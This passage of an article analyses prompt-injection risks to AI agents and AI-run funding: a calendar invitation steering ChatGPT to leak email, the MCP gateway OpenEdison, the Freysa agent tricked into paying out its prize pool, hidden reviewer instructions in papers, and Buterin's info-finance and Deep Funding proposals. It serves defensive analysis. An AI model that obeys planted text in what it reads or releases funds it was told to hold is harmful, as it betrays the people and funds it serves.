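Another commenter, aaronharnly, objected to the words "without risk", "solves" and "Guaranteed" in the project's description. 76SlashDolphin called this fair criticism and promised to change the wording. EdisonWatch advertised a "guaranteed data exfiltration blocker" in its launch article, but admitted there that the rule could be restrictive and needed too much human intervention. It later said, more modestly, that the tool "helps address" the problem.

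OpenEdison used a language model to label each tool when the user added it. A commenter, 8note, asked whether a malicious tool could mislead that model through its own description. 76SlashDolphin agreed that it could, but said that a malicious tool would endanger any MCP user and that OpenEdison relied on its users to choose legitimate ones. The developer added that the gateway used no model while running, so an invitation could not change the labels later.

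An honest labelling mistake could be just as damaging. A sample configuration from EdisonWatch labels reading a local file as private but not as untrusted, although a downloaded file can contain a stranger's text. If someone labelled the calendar and the inbox the same way, the gateway would treat the session as free of untrusted content, and its main rule would not block the email. A second rule might still block it, because the gateway also labels each tool public, private or secret, and can stop a session that has read private data from writing to anything public. But that rule also depends on the email tool being labelled correctly.

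OpenEdison is free for individual users, but EdisonWatch sells a version for organisations, and its launch article ends by inviting companies to book a demonstration. The rule comes from Willison's analysis, which he published without a product to sell, and anyone can inspect the gateway's code. EdisonWatch's commercial interest is therefore more reason to doubt the guarantee it promises than to doubt the rule.

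### Settings that users can change

The simplest precaution in Developer Mode is to select fewer tools for each conversation. Someone asking about the day's appointments can select the calendar and leave out email. ChatGPT then cannot search the inbox or send mail. The user can select the email tool in a separate conversation, which would not contain the text of the invitation.

This works only if the user also turns off the automatic use of OpenAI's own connectors, because ChatGPT could otherwise still consult Gmail through them. ChatGPT could still read a malicious invitation when the user asks about the calendar, but the inbox would then be harder to reach.

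OpenAI also advises users to check each confirmation carefully and to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make it easier for planted text to influence the agent. Miyamura's victim made a fairly narrow request, to look at the calendar and prepare for the day, so wording it more carefully would have helped less than checking the recipient's address.

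Google Calendar's stricter invitation settings also help. The known-senders setting would still let in an event from a contact whose account an attacker had taken over. Showing only invitations the user has answered gives stronger protection, but the user must answer each one before it appears. Neither setting blocks hostile text in an ordinary email, which ChatGPT can read as soon as it searches the inbox.

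## Buterin's argument against letting an AI govern

Vitalik Buterin replied on X to Miyamura's video on 13 September 2025, the day after Miyamura posted it. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain network whose community pays for much of its shared software through grants, and some members would like an AI to decide who receives them. "This is also why naive 'AI governance' is a bad idea," he wrote, in a post that ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reproduced. He meant governance by an AI, not the regulation of AI companies. He predicted that if an AI allocates funding, "people WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever it might read them.

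### The argument step by step

The post is only a few sentences long and leaves most of its reasoning unstated. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An AI that allocates grants has to read what applicants write.
2. Applicants gain money if their text manipulates the AI.
3. If one fixed model makes all the decisions, applicants can try different wordings until something works.
4. The money therefore goes to the best manipulators, who may not have the best projects.

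The first premise is hard to avoid, because even if a fund gave its AI only numbers, such as download counts, applicants could inflate them. The second is stronger for grants than for email. An email thief has to want to commit a crime, but every applicant has a reason to sway the AI a little, since applications are meant to persuade. No sharp line separates an honest boast from a phrase chosen because a model overrates it.

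The third premise needs more support, because someone who applies once a year and hears only yes or no cannot probe the model much. Buterin gave that support in a January 2024 essay on combining AI with blockchains. If the model is open, an attacker can download it, test thousands of wordings in private and submit only the one that works. If the model is secret, the public cannot check that it treats applicants fairly. He suggested using cryptography to prove that a hidden model had run correctly, and limiting how often anyone could query it.

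Better models weaken this premise but don't remove it. Even at the 0.21% success rate OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, an applicant who made 1,000 independent attempts in private would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the 88% is only a rough guide.

The same essay sorted uses of AI by their part in a game. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024) lists these parts as player, interface, rules and objective. Cryptonewz (2024) reported that Buterin thought AI was most viable as a player, with a human-designed mechanism setting the incentives. AI as the rules would include an "AI judge" whose decisions are carried out automatically by a DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation that holds funds and votes on a blockchain. Blockhead (2024) quoted him as calling this use the "most risky". An AI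 that allocates grants on its own is a judge of this kind, so the 2025 post applied a view he already held.

### How far the email leak supports it

Miyamura's demonstration supports the early steps of the argument, since a stranger's text steered a system that had power over someone else's property. It supports the conclusion less well, because a funding body has options that a ChatGPT user lacks. The fund can accept only a short form, so that the model never reads an applicant's website or code. It can also wait a month before paying and invite objections in the meantime, which leaves time to cancel a payment, whereas a leaked email can't be recalled. For large grants, it can have a person read every application.

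Most of these precautions return important decisions to people, which may be why Buterin directed his warning at "naive" AI governance. His argument is strong against a system that reads any input and pays out immediately, but much weaker against one that drafts recommendations for a committee. A committee that approves every draft without reading it, however, would be little better than the AI alone.

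Two earlier cases offer some evidence on whether people would behave as he predicted. In November 2024 the developers of an AI agent called Freysa gave it control of a prize pool and told it never to release the money. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message, and the fees enlarged the pool. After 481 messages failed, a player persuaded the agent that its function for sending money was for receiving it, and offered a contribution of $100. Freysa called the function and paid out about $47,000. This fits the third premise closely, since earlier attempts were public and each player could learn from them. But the contest invited people to attack the agent, and Freysa had no honest applicants to choose between and no human to check its decision.

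The second case involved researchers with ordinary careers at stake. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers from 14 institutions. The instructions, in white text or tiny type, told AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. Some of the researchers said the text was a trap for reviewers who were using AI against the rules. Whatever their motives, they planted it without knowing whether an AI would read it, which is close to what Buterin predicted for grants. Seventeen papers is a tiny number, though a search for crude phrases would miss subtler instructions. The discovery also did not establish that the instructions had changed any reviewer's decision.

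### Info finance

Buterin's post also proposed an alternative, which he called info finance. The fund would let anyone enter a model, rather than choosing a single one itself. Anyone could also trigger a spot check of a decision, which a human jury would carry out. He argued that this would be more robust because the fund would have a variety of models at any moment, and because entrants and outside speculators would profit from finding and correcting mistakes.

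The name comes from his November 2024 essay. In passages reproduced by Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024), he described starting with a fact one wants to know and then setting out to "deliberately design a market to optimally elicit that information". The simplest case is a prediction market, in which people bet on a future event and the price is an estimate of its probability.

In *From prediction markets to info finance*, Buterin borrowed an idea from the economist Robin Hanson for decisions that need judgement. If a community trusts a human panel that is too slow and expensive to use every time, it can open a market for each decision on what the panel would say. It convenes the panel in perhaps 0.01% of cases, chosen at random or because trading was heavy, and pays the traders according to the panel's answer. In the other cases it uses the market's prediction. Traders do not know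 which cases the panel will hear, so they have to predict all of them well. Human experts would not study a market for a few dollars' profit, but Buterin expected AI traders to make even a market with $10 of trading useful.

In a hypothetical example of how this could correct a manipulated model, a fund receives 1,000 applications, and a jury will examine 20 of them and score each from 0 to 100. Each application has a token, which entrants use their models to trade. If the jury examines an application, its token pays one cent per point. Otherwise, the fund cancels that token's trades and refunds the traders. The final prices determine the grants.

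One application contains planted text that fools several models, and their owners bid the token up to 90 cents. Another entrant's model ignores the text and estimates that a jury would award 30 points. That entrant sells 1,000 tokens at an average of 60 cents each, which pushes the price down to 30 cents. If the jury awards 30 points, the entrant owes 30 cents on every token and makes $300 at the expense of those who trusted the fooled models. The fund also gains, because it now bases the grant on a price of 30 cents even if the jury never reviews the application.

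With random selection, however, the jury has only a 2% chance of examining that application, so the entrant's expected profit is $6, which may not be worth the trouble. The right to trigger a check matters because, if a check costs $100, the entrant can buy one and still make $200. If the entrant is wrong and the jury awards 90 points, the entrant loses $300 on the tokens as well as the fee, which discourages frivolous challenges.

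### What Deep Funding has shown

The main attempt to apply the idea is Deep Funding, which began in the winter of 2024–25 with about $200,000 from Buterin. The project, whose slogan was "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel", divides money among the open-source projects that Ethereum depends on. Jurors compare two projects at a time and say which is more valuable and by how much, while competing models assign every project a share of the money.

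An Ethereum Foundation employee explained the method in *Distilled Human Judgment* using the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but can grade only 100. Several AI models grade all 1,000, and the model that best matches the teacher's 100 grades decides the rest. In the first version, organisers ranked the models this way and gave prizes to the most accurate. Later they added a market. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta proposed in *Deep Funding*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, that anyone who thought a project's share was wrong could trade against it or pay for a jury to evaluate it. They expected these paid evaluations to be rare because the possibility of one would deter manipulation.

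The trial in late 2025 used about 700 comparisons of 45 projects. According to the organisers' update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers supplied about $44,000 to keep the market working and got about $38,000 back, so the information cost them roughly $6,000. These results are an encouraging sign that people will build models to predict a jury. But a model can make money by predicting the jury well even if the jury is poor at recognising valuable software.

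The jury has been the harder part. In *Deepfunding Jury Analysis*, kronosapiens (2025) examined 611 votes by 51 jurors. Two jurors who judged the same pair of projects chose the same one 89% of the time when the projects were very different, and 63% of the time for Ethereum's main components, which are closer in importance and receive most of the money. Random choices would match half the time, and the 63% rests on only 60 pairs, so it is weak evidence that the jurors shared a standard. Longer thinking did not noticeably help.

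The jurors' estimates of how much more valuable one project was than another caused more trouble. Allan Niemerg, who built the jurors' later voting app, reported in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the typical juror judged one project five times as valuable as the other, while all the comparisons taken together implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix. After the organisers reconciled that vote with the others, Solidity was due about a quarter of all the funding. The juror could not have foreseen this result and may not have intended it.

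A larger round was to divide $350,000 among 98 projects and the software they depend on. By the time of the organisers' update, it had attracted about $1,500 in trades and was still unsettled. Deep Funding has therefore done more to test whether models can imitate a jury than to test whether the mechanism withstands an attack, which is the question Buterin's post raised.

### Where info finance could fail

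Competing models protect a fund only if they make different mistakes. If every entrant builds on the same two or three large language models, one piece of planted text may fool most of them at once. In principle, a model that isn't fooled then becomes more profitable, as in the invented example, but someone must have such a model and enough money to move the price.

Deep Funding produced an unexpected version of this problem. To help jurors judge dozens of minor components, Niemerg's app showed them shares that an AI had already filled in and asked them to correct the errors. One contest entrant, Anas, reasoned in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that most jurors would change only a few values, and so predicted the jury's answers mainly from the AI's figures. Another entrant trained a model on the jury's published answers and found that the AI's ranking was by far its most useful input.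 The entrants were to some extent predicting the AI whose figures the jurors had seen, and a market cannot correct an error that the jury shares with the models.

Planted text could also have influenced the jurors through the app. For each main project, an AI wrote a summary based partly on the project's README, an introductory file that the developers write. Jurors praised these summaries more than any other feature. Niemerg found that without further guidance a model produced promotional language, and curbed this by telling it how highly the project already ranked. Nothing suggests that anyone planted instructions in a README, but a human jury is a weaker safeguard if it learns about the applicants from an AI that has read their text.

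Juries can also be hard to fill. Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation publicised the app, but only about 20 jurors completed the full process, and most of the useful answers came after someone contacted the jurors personally. Niemerg recommended funding a project only if someone connected with it had served as a juror. That would bring in people who know the software, but they would be judging a contest that included their own project.

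Lobbying is even easier when few people decide. Three people choose which jurors' answers count in the $350,000 round, and the organisers acknowledge that this committee "holds significant power". The organisers require jurors to explain their choices, which gives the committee something to check but also rewards those who argue well. Buterin's essay assumes that the community already trusts its human panel, so any doubts about the panel also apply to the rest of the mechanism.

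Yeung and colleagues state a related objection mathematically. If *w* is a project's true share and *b* is the jurors' average bias, a trader who knows both will trade until the price reaches *w* + *b*, because that is what the token is expected to pay. The market would then reproduce the jurors' bias. They propose hiding the jurors' identities, or choosing jurors only after trading ends, so that traders cannot predict the bias and have to aim at the true value. This works for the quirks of individual jurors, but not for a bias that everyone knows the whole community shares, such as a preference for famous projects.

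A random sample may also miss rare manipulation. If 10 of the 1,000 hypothetical applications contained planted text, a random sample of 20 would miss all ten about 82% of the time. Buterin's answer is to let anyone trigger a check, but somebody must first suspect the application and expect to earn more than the check costs. Large thefts would attract challengers, but an applicant who inflated a small grant by a third might go unchallenged.

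The organisers of Deep Funding argue that attempts to cheat strengthen the market. If a project buys its own tokens to raise its share, it overpays, and other traders profit when the jury's answer arrives. But the project also receives a larger grant. In the $350,000 round, an extra half percentage point would be worth $1,750, more than all the trades the update reported. Whether cheating pays depends on how much it costs to move the price and how quickly others move it back. In *Deep Funding*, Gasquez, who took part in both the contest and the market, warned that a project might find it worthwhile to buy at the last minute, when nobody had time to respond.

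Gasquez also asked why the organisers shouldn't skip the market and pay projects directly based on the jurors' comparisons. For 45 projects, this seems hard to answer. The case for info finance depends on there being far more decisions than people can judge, so it is stronger for the thousands of smaller components, where the jury's evidence is thinnest.

Buterin himself has criticized the design. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* reported that he praised Deep Funding for rewarding merit and keeping people in control, but thought it suited a "stable era" in which a large community could agree to put its money into one mechanism.

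### Personal AI stewards

In January 2026 Buterin again warned against DAOs run by AI. The next month he proposed giving each member of a DAO a personal AI steward to vote on their behalf. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* described these stewards as private language models trained on a person's writing and stated values. They would vote on routine matters and refer important or unclear ones to their owners. Buterin proposed them because few members have time to study every proposal, and those who hand their votes to a delegate lose their influence over what the delegate does.

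This is consistent with the 2025 post. A steward casts one person's vote under rules that people have set, so it is a player in the game rather than the judge. Buterin drew the same distinction in an interview with crypto.news, *Exclusive Vitalik Buterin’s take on the AI versus humans debate*, and also said that no single model should dominate.

But stewards would face the same attack, because they have to read proposals from people who want the DAO's money. Every steward would read the same text, so if stewards built on one popular model held most of the votes, a wording that fooled that model could decide the result, much as if the DAO had put the model in charge. Training each steward on its owner's opinions would make their preferences differ, but not necessarily their resistance to planted instructions. An attacker could also test wordings on their own steward before submitting the proposal.

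The rule about referring important matters to the owner has a weakness if the steward decides what is important. An attacker could plant text that describes a large payment as routine, and the owner would never see the request. A DAO could avoid this by requiring the owner to vote personally on any payment above a certain sum, under a fixed rule that no wording in a proposal could change. Owners would then have to read those requests, and Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code suggests that many would approve them without looking closely.

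Stewards also lack the incentive that made info finance attractive, which is that anyone who spots a manipulated model can make money by correcting it. A member whose steward votes sensibly gains nothing from noticing that another member's steward has been manipulated, and may have no way to notice if the stewards are private. A delay between the vote and the payment, with a right to demand a human review, would give members a chance to object. Any one steward could at least do less damage than a single AI treasurer, provided that the steward could only vote and had no access to its owner's money.
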